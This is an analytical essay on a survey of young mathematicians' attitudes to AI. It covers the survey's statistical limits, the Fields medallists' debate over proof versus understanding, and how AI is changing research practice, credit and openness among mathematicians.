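Brandenberger and colleagues single out the 69.9% in their conclusion and ask what it means for the future of the field. That depends a lot on how the survey question was worded. They asked whether the probability of continuing had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", but not by how much. Someone who went from 90% sure of staying to 85% counts the same as someone who went from 90% to 10%.

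The difference matters for predicting how many people will leave, because the published figure is consistent with both small and large changes. If the chance of staying had fallen by 10 percentage points for everyone who answered "down", risen by 10 for everyone who answered "up", and not changed for anyone else, the average would have fallen by about 6 points, which a department might barely notice. If the changes were 50 points instead, the average would have fallen by about 30, and many departments would struggle to replace the people they lost.

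The question also doesn't mention AI. It comes right after one that does, so most respondents probably had AI in mind, but a postdoc whose grant had just fallen through could have given the same answer for that reason.

The question before it asked whether respondents had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI. Radar Digital reports that 81% had, that 8% had already decided to change, and that 56% were undecided. It doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all respondents or only of the 81%, but in either case only about 20 people had decided to change. Changing plans doesn't necessarily mean leaving mathematics. One respondent wondered about studying something more applied, and another was thinking of moving into AI safety. A third planned to carry on as before but expected that AI would eventually force them out.

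Some of the coverage claimed more than the survey answers support. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) says in its headline that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting. That figure includes postdocs, and it measures a lower reported chance of staying, not a wish to leave. Romero calls the chart a picture of a dying field, but later concedes that the answers record only a change in the odds people give themselves, and that students might feel better once things settle down. He argues more broadly that a field can die because people stop entering it, even if it keeps producing theorems. That could turn out to be right, but testing it would require counts of applications and departures, which the survey doesn't include.

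Respondents also said how they would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on. About three-quarters of the 264 who answered said they would be unhappy, including 86 who would be "very unhappy". Only six respondents would be "very happy". The question covered both an AI lab solving the problem and an individual solving it with a single prompt, so the answers don't separate resentment of AI companies from disappointment at losing a race to a colleague.

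### How respondents use AI

Most respondents use AI for research. Of the 227 who said what they use it for, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors and 54% to prove specific results. Only 13% use it to generate whole proofs.

These percentages leave out 41 people who skipped the question, most of whom hardly use AI, according to Brandenberger and colleagues. If you count them as using it for none of these tasks, the share of all respondents who search the literature with AI falls to about 72%, and the share who have it prove specific results falls to about 46%. About 11%, or 30 people, have it write whole proofs, so the kind of use that made headlines in 2026 was still uncommon among these young mathematicians in September.

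More than half of those who use AI for research don't enjoy it. Some comments help explain why they continue. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feared falling behind people who do. Another got more done with AI but had become much more pessimistic because it seemed likely to overtake them within a year or so at the work still left to them. The survey asked about enjoyment but not about how good respondents thought AI was at mathematics. One respondent, who had tried AI and found it "deeply incompetent at original research", called this omission a large gap.

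About 112 respondents, or roughly four in ten of everyone who took the survey, pay for at least part of their own AI access. They make up 62% of the 181 who answered a question about how they pay for a subscription. Of those 181, 23% get access through their department or university, 20% through an adviser or research group, and 12% get it free from an AI lab. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

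DeepTech reports that about 17% of respondents, or around 46 people, use ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top plan at $200 a month. It describes them as squeezing the money out of their stipends. Some surely do, but Brandenberger and colleagues asked about models and payment in separate questions, so advisers could be paying for some of the subscriptions.

### What they value and what worries them

Brandenberger and colleagues also asked respondents to choose up to five favourite aspects of being in mathematics, a limit meant to stop people ticking everything. According to DeepTech, understanding an area deeply and creating or appreciating beauty came first, and solving problems came third. Many respondents could still care about solving problems, and the ranking doesn't show which of their choices they would find hardest to lose. More than half also said they wouldn't want a career in which explaining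 finished proofs was the main creative work.

Another question listed problems that mathematicians had raised and asked which worried respondents significantly. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% chose the movement of research funding to private AI labs. The number of problems people chose correlated with their general opinion of AI in mathematics, presumably because critics found more to object to. Enthusiasts and critics agreed most in worrying about AI's effects outside mathematics, the strain on reviewing, and unequal access to computing power. These shared worries may be the most useful results for people writing rules, since a department or journal could act on the last two without first settling whether AI is good for mathematics.

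Respondents who left boxes unticked could look unconcerned in a tally of worries about mathematics while being more frightened of AI than anyone else in the survey. One felt "weird" ticking most of the list, because many thoughtful people think AI could kill everyone within a few years and the other worries seemed small next to that. Another compared worrying about mathematicians' careers to a dinosaur worrying that the meteor's shadow would spoil a trip to the beach.

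DeepTech reports that more than half of those who answered gave their department poor marks for its response to AI. One respondent wrote that their department was "flailing", with many members angry in private and none committed to anything. Another wanted guidance on the job market "instead of platitudes". However, the form opened only nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and few universities change a policy that quickly. A poor mark also doesn't imply support for a particular policy. Some respondents wanted AI limited to checking proofs and learning, while another thought that publicly funded mathematicians have a duty to work efficiently and should weigh that before refusing to use it.

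### How much the figures can bear

Brandenberger and colleagues say nobody should treat the survey as rigorous data collection. They call it an "informal temperature check" and warn that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and which groups they contacted. Readers can still estimate roughly how far off the figures could be.

If the 266 people who answered the question about staying were a random sample of all young mathematicians, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.699 × 0.301 / 266), or about 5.5 percentage points. You could then be fairly confident that the true share was between 64% and 75%.

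The respondents chose whether to answer, and the 5.5-point margin of error doesn't account for this self-selection, which is the most important source of error. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people received the form. A student who was worried about AI had more reason to fill it out than one who wasn't. Colleagues who share a mailing list or group chat may also have similar opinions, in which case 266 answers carry less information than 266 independent ones would.

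A small example shows how much self-selection could matter. Take 1,000 young mathematicians, of whom 540 think they are now less likely to stay and 460 don't. If 40% of the first group answer the survey but only 20% of the second, you get 216 answers from people who are less likely to stay and 92 from everyone else. The survey would then report 70%, when the true share is 54%. The same calculation for other response rates gives:

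| How likely people whose chances had fallen were to answer, compared with everyone else | True share behind the reported 69.9% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 82% |
| Equally likely | 70% |
| Twice as likely | 54% |
| Three times as likely | 44% |

The top row is included because the bias could run the other way, since people who had already given up on mathematics might not have bothered with a survey about its future. Twice as likely seems a reasonable guess for a moderate bias in the expected direction, but we can't tell from the answers which row is right, so it would be unwise to quote the 69.9% as the share of young mathematicians in general.

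The balance between pessimists and optimists is much harder to explain by response bias. About 186 people said their chance of staying had fallen, and about 24 said it had risen. If the two groups were equally common among all young mathematicians, pessimists must have been nearly eight times as likely as optimists to answer. For the question about tenure-track jobs, they must have been 11 times as likely. Biases that large are hard to believe, particularly as AI enthusiasts also had reasons to respond. A fairly ordinary bias could erase the result on enjoyment, where the split was 55% to 31%, a ratio of less than two to one.

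The questions may have influenced respondents' views. One respondent hadn't thought about misinformation or military contracts when using AI for research until the form asked about them, and promised to think about them more often. By the time people reached the later questions, they had spent several minutes considering what AI might do to their careers, which could have made some answers more pessimistic.

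The survey's timing also matters, because opinions were changing quickly. OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October, two days before the form closed, when almost all the answers were already in. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks after the form closed. The respondents may be gloomier now, since they have had more reason to be. But they answered just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when the shock was fresh, and one of them thought that many mathematicians were grieving and would feel more positive with time. Finding out would require another survey, ideally with the same questions and the same people.

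### Other surveys

Others have tried to find out what mathematicians think of AI or how they use it, but none of these efforts directly checks the MIT figures. The closest in spirit is *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026), which appeared in late October. Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, offered a choice of six or 14 questions to anyone involved in mathematical research, at any career stage. Some questions are about respondents' place in the profession and the economy, so that readers can see what each person has at stake. Hagen checks that respondents are genuine and posts their answers in full, with or without their names. The questionnaire is a good way to learn why people hold their opinions, but it isn't designed to measure how common those opinions are.

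In November, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, pointed out a poll in which mathematicians rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Participants must show that they have published a journal article in the last five years. This keeps out strangers but also, as theHigherGeometer noted, many graduate students, who were most of the respondents to the MIT survey. After rating a statement, participants see how everyone else voted on it, which might influence how they rate the next one.

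Looking at papers instead of asking people avoids the problem of volunteers. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new paper posted in classical analysis and representation theory between 14 and 18 September and recorded whether it had a statement about AI, so no author could opt out of the sample. But this method picks up only what authors disclose, and one respondent to the MIT survey suspected that people weren't being truthful about how much they used AI.

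Some earlier surveys were mostly about tools. In *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics* (October 2025), Li invited mathematicians and specialists in formal proof to describe how they used AI or why they didn't, and offered $30 gift cards to three respondents chosen at random. A prize gives people without strong opinions some reason to answer, and the MIT form didn't offer one. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) includes a survey in which 18 people named the AI tools they used for formal proofs. Four of them mentioned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, although it wasn't among the examples given. Eighteen people are too few to show how common each tool is.

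MIT's student newspaper had already shown one way to do better when it surveyed the whole institute about language models in November 2025 (The Tech, 2025). It received more than 1,000 responses, 248 from graduate students or postdocs. The university's research office helped design the survey. The newspaper asked for each person's department or major to compare the respondents with the student body, and found that the undergraduates matched enrolment well. A future survey of young mathematicians could make the same comparison by field and career stage. This wouldn't remove the bias towards people who care about AI, but it would reveal some of the cruder distortions.

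Under Hagen's post, an anonymous reader asked for a multiple-choice survey with a check on who was answering, and charts that broke down opinion by career stage, employment, country, gender and home ownership. Hagen replied that, as far as he knew, other people were planning one with help from social scientists.

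## Proof and understanding

Alpöge's proof showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet fully explain why. Mathematicians disagree about how much such an explanation matters, as they did long before AI could prove anything interesting.

### Knowing that and knowing why

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist with a research group in Cambridge, encountered a version of the problem as a child. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with cubes. The gaps between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. For fourth powers, the gaps become constant after one more round, at 24. Gowers found by experiment that for nth powers the constant is always n!, which is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

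You can prove this for cubes by multiplying out the third-round gap starting at x. That gap is (x + 3)³ − 3(x + 2)³ + 3(x + 1)³ − x³, and everything cancels except 6. The proof is complete, but it doesn't show what to expect for fifth powers. A better argument starts with a single round. Since (x + 1)ⁿ − xⁿ is nxⁿ⁻¹ plus lower powers of x, each round lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power. After n rounds, only n! is left. The same argument shows that 5x² + 3x will end at 5 × 2 = 10, although the question was only about pure powers.

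Someone who has only multiplied out the brackets knows that the result is true, but someone who knows the second argument understands why it is true, well enough to explain it, adapt it and use it elsewhere.

A community can also understand a theorem that none of its members understands completely. One specialist knows the geometry, another knows the estimates, and a student can find both. One of the young mathematicians surveyed by Brandenberger and colleagues compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, where every plank is solid but the person crossing has never touched the rock walls of the valley and doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. The respondent wrote that before AI, nobody could re-derive every proof alone either, but you could usually find someone who had walked the path.

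The classic statement of this view is William Thurston's 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". Thurston, a Fields medallist who transformed the study of three-dimensional spaces, was replying to Frank Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, who now sits on the Yang–Mills committee. They had asked for a clearer line between rigorous and speculative work. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, says in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that Thurston opened by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than what they accomplish. Thurston answered, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

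Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he proved one major theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising students to avoid it because Thurston was solving all its open problems. He thought people left because his papers were too hard to get into and gave them answers when they wanted to understand, not because the good questions had run out. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining how he thought and left more for others to prove, and that field grew.

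### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians had already faced a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one.

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. If it had a country with three or fewer neighbours, you could leave that country blank and colour the rest with four colours, since the rest is a smaller map. The blank country's neighbours would use at most three colours, so you could fill it in with the fourth. The smallest map that needs a fifth colour therefore has no such country. They then listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements, showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them, and used more than a thousand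 hours of computer time to show that it cannot contain any of them.

Some mathematicians doubted that the computer had got it right. Those doubts have gone, because another team published a simpler version with 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. But after 50 years, nobody has found a short explanation of why four colours are enough. Thurston thought the original fuss had little to do with doubts about correctness, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

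Mathematics survived the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, which gives some comfort. But that was one theorem, and Appel and Haken could explain their whole strategy, even though the casework was too long to check by hand.

### The medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration that turned Thurston's view into a complaint about AI companies. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that it grew out of a week of discussion among them, and that they put speed ahead of wider consultation. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. The main argument has four steps:

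1. The primary goal of research mathematics is conceptual understanding.
2. Solving famous problems has been a tool for reaching that goal, and a sign of getting there.
3. AI can produce the solutions directly, without the understanding that used to come with them.
4. A race to solve problems can therefore damage the goal that the problems were for.

The conclusion is milder than the title. The medallists write that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", but they also think AI could speed up genuine understanding. They think the outcome depends largely on decisions by the people who control the technology.

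### Is understanding the goal?

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it, mainly because of the first step. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mostly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mostly want to understand, and value problems as a way to do that. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, sees no consensus on the goals. The organizers of a 2025 workshop in Leiden heard such varied opinions that *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) warns against simple generalizations about what mathematicians value. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, one of the 25, takes the other side and calls human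 understanding the goal of mathematical research.

Another objection is that people who apply mathematics often need only to know that a result is true. In 1976 Gary Miller found a test for prime numbers that is certain to be fast and correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. In a later version by Eric Bach, you run a simple check on n with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which for a 20-digit number means at most about 4,240 checks. Alpöge's theorem removes the need to assume the hypothesis. Programmers already had other good tests, so the practical gain is small, but anyone can now rely on Miller's without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He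 would welcome useful truths even if no one could follow the proofs.

This works for results that somebody is waiting to use, but many famous problems aren't like that. Engineers had little need for the Navier–Stokes answer, or for knowing whether the number ζ(3) = 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, about 1.202, is a fraction. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that it isn't. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago has wondered about ζ(3) since he was 15. Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* that the proof has inspired him for over 30 years because it hints at a deeper connection between two areas, not because of its conclusion. Learning the conclusion without the proof would have given him almost nothing.

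The first step is therefore too strong as a description of what all mathematicians want. But the argument requires only that understanding be one important goal that people could lose by accident, and Gowers and Litt both accept this.

### Famous problems as a proxy

Solving a famous problem was a good sign of understanding because there was no easier way to solve one than by understanding it. A problem that no one had managed to solve for 50 years usually needed a new idea, and the person who had the idea could explain it to others. The medallists say a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications followed, ideally ending in a textbook.

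M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, accepts that understanding matters more than results but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Replying in Proofs and Prompts, Doğan points out that departments count papers and citations, and that committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. It would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at producing it. That is a fair criticism of universities, but it doesn't weaken the medallists' argument. If institutions have come to value papers and citations for their own sake, a machine that is very good at producing them will do more harm.

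Litt argues that theorems alone were never the goal of mathematics. A computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of logic forever, proving theorem after theorem regardless of what they meant, but nobody would call that a success.

Sanderson proposes a better proxy, the "motivated explanation", which shows how anyone would think of an idea. A proof can begin with a definition without saying why it is needed, but a motivated explanation introduces the definition only once the reader can see the problem it solves. It may start with a wrong idea that is easy to relate to and then repair it. Sanderson admits that nobody will ever build a program like Lean to check such explanations. This might also help explain why AI models prove things better than they explain them, since developers can train a model on proofs that a computer can check but have no comparable test for whether a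 reader has understood.

### Whether AI separates the two

People have also produced proofs that hardly anyone understood. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Calegari recounts that Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme in 1972 and announced success in 1983, but one case stayed open for another two decades until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished it. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and Nguyen sees no great difference between doing that and building on a machine's formal proof.

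Somebody had understood each part of the classification, even if nobody understood all of it, so anyone with a question could in principle find someone to ask. That isn't always possible now. One survey respondent needed to understand a fully AI-generated paper to continue a project, but couldn't even understand the statement of its main theorem. None of the paper's human authors could make it much clearer, and the project had been stuck for several weeks.

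AI can also explain mathematics. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports using it to understand ideas better as well as to prove new theorems. A survey respondent reads papers much faster because AI usually answers questions that once had to wait for an adviser. Doğan asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. Calegari calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written", despite some tremendous ideas, but later models could write better. Litt warns mathematicians against building their future on whatever AI does badly now, because models improve faster than universities adapt.

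Readers still have to put in work to understand a good explanation. Another respondent had started asking AI to go through difficult arguments step by step, and found it harder each time to go back to working them out alone. Akshay Venkatesh raised a similar concern in April, telling Quanta Magazine that mathematicians risked losing direct experience of understanding.

So the third step is right that AI has made it possible to routinely get proofs without anyone understanding them. But it doesn't follow that people can't understand them later, perhaps with a machine's help.

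### The harm from racing

Thurston's experience with foliations is some evidence for the last step, and Calegari gives another example. He regards the classification of finite simple groups as a huge success that also reduced interest in the subject. Once the famous problem was solved, most mathematicians turned elsewhere, although rich questions remained. People did all the proving in both cases, so mathematicians can lose interest in a field even without AI.

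David Bessis, a mathematician who left to found a machine-learning company, did similar damage by announcing a theorem without ever writing up the proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says he thought of the theorem, his best, just before his last invited talk and announced it informally at the end, in one line on a slide. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. AI companies can now do this to hundreds of fields at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another of the 25, found after OpenAI's October release that the list of claimed solutions included every major open problem he had ever publicly mentioned.

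Tao worries about the supply of good open problems. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he says that people are mining them "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour can now set off an AI effort to solve a problem before the original research has reached its potential. The speed matters because mathematicians develop theory while they work on a problem. According to DeepTech, Tao still expected in October that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. Another 24 years of attempts would probably have produced a good deal of theory, whether or not they succeeded.

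However, an answer can show people where to look. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős on the unit distance problem. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. Calegari is optimistic for similar reasons. He thinks solving every problem in his own area would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford objects to keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

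Whether a solved problem opens a field or closes it seems to depend on how well somebody explains the solution and whether anyone still has a reason to continue. The companies could improve the explanations fairly easily by waiting until they have a readable paper before announcing a result. Um Sang-il of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science complains in 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* ("AI that benchmarks mathematics is a serious problem"), that mathematicians traditionally took their time over a finished paper, developed it further and then gave talks on it, and that he found very little of this in the AI announcements. Preserving a reason to continue is harder, and this worries people who rejected the declaration as well as those who signed it. Gowers fears that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands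 it.

### An unread proof and an oracle

The original Riemann proof is a clear case of knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why. Reading its roughly 17 million lines at one line a second would take about 590 eight-hour days, and you wouldn't follow much at that speed. The theorem is as certain as any in mathematics, and anyone can use it. But what mathematicians usually want most from a proof is its method, and hardly anyone can use this one.

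Five days later, though, there was a version with about 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours at the same speed. The length of a formal proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard the idea is. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, hopes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) that some of what he learned will carry over to mathematics. Programmers often maintain systems that nobody has read in full. They understand the structure and look up the details when something breaks. Perhaps a few dozen people will come to know the Riemann proof that way. It might also turn out like the proof of the four colour theorem, which people have shortened but never really explained.

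An oracle that correctly answered any mathematical question, but only with yes or no, could still give you proofs. You could first ask whether a theorem has a Lean proof of exactly 1,000 characters. If it does, you could ask whether one of these proofs begins with a character from the first half of a standard list of 128. Each answer halves the remaining options, so seven questions give you a possible first character. You could then find the second character the same way, keeping the first fixed, and so on. After about 7,000 questions you would have a complete proof that Lean will accept, but you might be no wiser about why the theorem is true. This suggests that proof, at least in its formal sense, is closer to bare truth than to understanding.

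The oracle would still be useful to someone who wanted to understand. They could check whether a lemma was true before spending a year on it, or find out exactly which assumption a theorem needed. One survey respondent was fairly relaxed about AI taking over the proving because they had only ever wanted to know the answers. Another expected that even a perfect oracle would reduce what mathematicians collectively understand, because human understanding would lose its market value and fewer people would be paid to study.

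Litt considers a far better machine, one that understands its results, explains them beautifully and has good taste in questions. He argues that people would still have to do the learning, so the machine wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, and that mathematicians would be needed more than ever. But he says this holds if we value human understanding, and a finance ministry might not. Mark Braverman of Princeton proposes a different role for mathematicians in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). He wants them to decide what should happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen, as if they were spectators, since someone has to choose the questions even with an oracle.

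### Proof digestion

If machines find the proofs and Lean checks them, people could still do the work that comes next. In the survey, Brandenberger and colleagues called this work "proof digestion", which they defined as everything between a proof's formal validation and the community's deep understanding of it, such as giving talks, writing surveys, talking to colleagues and contributing to textbooks. Tao described much the same work at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, when he warned that a scarcity of proofs could give way to an overload.

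Someone digesting the Riemann proof would have to find the few steps that carry the main idea, work out simpler cases where the idea already works, remove whatever the argument doesn't need, and connect the rest to what number theorists know. Rubinstein's guide only begins this work. Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn (not the AI entrepreneur of the same name), would build the whole profession around it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) proposes defining a mathematician as someone who strives to understand human understanding of mathematics. He also opposes using LLMs, on environmental and ethical grounds.

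Most young mathematicians don't seem to want a career centred on proof digestion. Question 6.2 asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if it became "the main creative task of human mathematicians", and more than half of the 265 who answered said no. Respondents also put understanding an area deeply among their favourite parts of mathematics, but understanding something yourself is different from helping other people understand it, and many mathematicians value the struggle to understand. The question also combined more explaining with less proving, so some of those who said no may like explaining but not want to do less proving.

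Some of the written answers are blunter. One respondent found it hard to imagine anyone funding proof digestion on a large scale, and thought the people promoting it mostly had tenure and were wondering what to do with themselves once machines outclassed them. Another expected a job reduced to digestion to be unpleasant, and hadn't seen a proposal they trusted for hiring people under such a system. A third was tired of tenured professors "pontificating about the value of mathematical understanding", which they said did nothing to ease the next generation's anxiety.

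The funding objection is the most serious. Universities already pay people to lecture and write textbooks, but mostly as part of a job they won by proving theorems. Calegari, who has a permanent post, agrees that tidying up the machines' work would be fairly thankless if there were nothing else to do. He compares it to the revised proof of the classification, which Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon worked on after most people had lost interest. He also wants mathematicians to look for new questions in the solved areas, and departments to reward them for it when hiring.

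A few respondents were more hopeful. One thought that specializing in teaching might bring better job security, and another hoped that mathematics could reorganize around collective understanding and human exposition. But even people who like this work may dislike the name "digestion". One respondent said the word came from AI companies' social media accounts and that mathematicians had never used it for understanding a proof, and asked Brandenberger and colleagues to stop using it. The medallists didn't use the word either when they described the same work six days before the survey opened.

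## Research practice, sharing of ideas and credit

AI has changed the everyday research of many mathematicians. Quanta Magazine dates the change to July 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then started playing around with them. Ragavan, a third-year doctoral student, later told Scientific American that the way he now does research "has nothing to do with how I did research two months ago".

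Chu reports that Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said at an MIT panel on 16 November 2026 that mathematics had changed more in the previous two months than in the previous hundred years. This is doubtful as history, since computers, email and online preprints all arrived within those hundred years, but it is probably a fair description of how the autumn felt.

### From choosing a problem to writing it up

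Mathematicians used to rely on reading, advice and taste to choose a problem. Now they can also give a candidate problem to a model and see how far it gets, which may save months of work on something a machine can already do. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues finds unsolved problems less daunting because they can always start by asking AI for ideas. But according to The Next Web, a technology news site, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that researchers may come to favour questions that are easy to automate over those that experts consider important.

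Mathematicians then have to find out what other people have already proved. Keyword searches are bad at this because two fields often use different words for the same idea, but a language model can match a question to a result that is worded differently. One survey respondent uses AI to search textbooks thousands of pages long for technical lemmas, the small results that help to prove bigger ones. An author De Bie contacted said AI had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

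These tools also invent references. When another respondent tested a model on a small lemma, the answer correctly described the lemma as true, but also called it well known, referred to citations that the model couldn't produce, and included a faulty proof. A made-up citation does little harm to anyone who looks it up. A search that misses earlier work is harder to catch, because there is no reference to look up and a mathematician may conclude that the result is new.

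Researchers then spend weeks or months trying things. One respondent asks a model to carry out an idea for solving a problem, and usually gets back either a counterexample or a "target" lemma that is almost harder than the original problem. They change their approach and ask again. Sometimes they make real progress, and sometimes they find that they know nothing about the problem. Both outcomes are useful because a bad idea fails sooner.

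Other respondents have AI write the code for their experiments. One thinks it has made them dozens or hundreds of times faster at writing it, but they get a lot of useless code that they can't review, and the details often differ from what they had in mind. A respondent who now rarely gets stuck had missed a few obvious observations because AI hadn't suggested them, and wrote that it's hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when you already have five.

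AI may save the most time on lemmas. One respondent says a proof that might once have taken a few days can now take an hour. The effect on a whole project is smaller, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If lemmas are 40% of the work and AI makes them 24 times faster, so that three eight-hour days become one hour, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/24, or about 62%, of its old time. To finish projects ten times as fast, you would have to hand over at least 90% of the work to AI.

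People also lose practice. One respondent spent two weeks proving a lemma, but the proof turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. They have stopped doing technical proofs by themselves and now concentrate on concepts, but aren't sure whether that is good or bad. Another uses AI to prove lemmas more than they would like, but won't ask it to solve whole problems, partly because they suspect it could.

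AI also helps with the paper itself, by finding slips that the author would have taken much longer to spot and showing people writing in a second language how mathematicians usually phrase things. It can write the entire paper, and some papers now have authors who can't explain them, like the one that stalled a survey respondent's project. Another respondent had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI. The respondent thinks the results are nice and good for their CV, but isn't proud of them.

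One respondent wants journals to reject any paper whose author can't submit a video lecture explaining it. This is a reasonable test, because authors who understand their work could record a lecture in an afternoon or so, but those who don't would find it much harder. A model could write the script, so an editor might also have to ask the author a question or two.

Some mathematicians don't use AI. The MIT panel called them "AI vegans" and discussed their prospects. One doctoral student who answered the survey avoids AI because handing over the thinking at this stage would hurt their ability to solve problems. Another respondent considers AI too unethical to use, however useful it is. But abstaining from AI is harder than giving up meat, because mathematicians who abstain still have to referee, cite and compete with work by people who don't. They also may not get credit for abstaining. One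 respondent, who had found AI a waste of time and money, feared people would assume they used it anyway.

The panellists were Kra, Buckmaster, Jacopo Borga of MIT and Michael Hopkins of Harvard, and they sometimes disagreed. Buckmaster said that mathematics needs human understanding to be important. Four days later, he and Alpöge released their heavily AI-assisted Navier–Stokes proof, so heavy users of AI can share some of the abstainers' values.

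### Scooping and secrecy

Being scooped means that someone else publishes the result you were working on before you do. This has always happened, but a competitor used to need the right expertise and several free months. Now anyone who hears a clearly stated question can give it to a model the same evening. Suppose you describe your problem to 50 people, and each has a 1% chance of doing this. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

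A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues described one such case, in which their research group presented unfinished work to a visiting graduate student. The group had agreed to work in the traditional way, using little AI and none to generate ideas. After the meeting, the visitor privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The respondent wasn't surprised that AI could solve it, but was unnerved that the visitor hadn't warned them. The visitor published nothing and went straight to the people concerned, so it isn't obvious which old rule they broke, but the group could no longer be the first to solve its own problem.

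Fear of this has made some people more secretive. One respondent used to love sharing ongoing work and is now afraid to. Another has become reluctant to post even finished preprints on social media. In an interview that KQED released on 28 October 2026 as part of the podcast series *Life, Automated*, Kra explained why some mathematicians were becoming wary of sharing unfinished ideas, and how she cautiously makes room for AI in her own research. Kra is a former president of the American Mathematical Society and still enthusiastically encourages students to enter the field, so this worry isn't confined to young people or pessimists.

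Finished papers may also be less open. Mathematicians often end a paper with a few questions they couldn't answer, and students elsewhere pick these up as projects. One respondent says mathematicians can't list such questions any more, because doing so makes it much more likely that someone will scoop their next paper. Another thinks partial results, such as a proof in two dimensions of a conjecture that covers every dimension, have become unpublishable. If someone uses AI to prove the full conjecture while a journal is considering the partial result, the journal may no longer want it.

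Some people also avoid well-known conjectures. One respondent had been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a problem and then seeing AI solve it from a single prompt. Another, who doesn't use AI, felt safe only with problems they had invented, and not very safe even then. This respondent had seen AI announcements kill their collaborators' papers. One announcement was about non-sofic groups, which are symmetry structures that finite ones can't approximate. The other was about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in a random network, and whether an infinite cluster exists at the exact threshold for one to appear.

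Each of these decisions makes sense for the person making it, but together they leave everyone else worse off. Partial results often contain the methods that later solve the whole problem, and an unfinished idea mentioned in conversation can save someone a year of work. It's unclear how common such secrecy is, since the survey had no multiple-choice question about it, but it's probably not rare, given that the respondents and Kra all noticed it.

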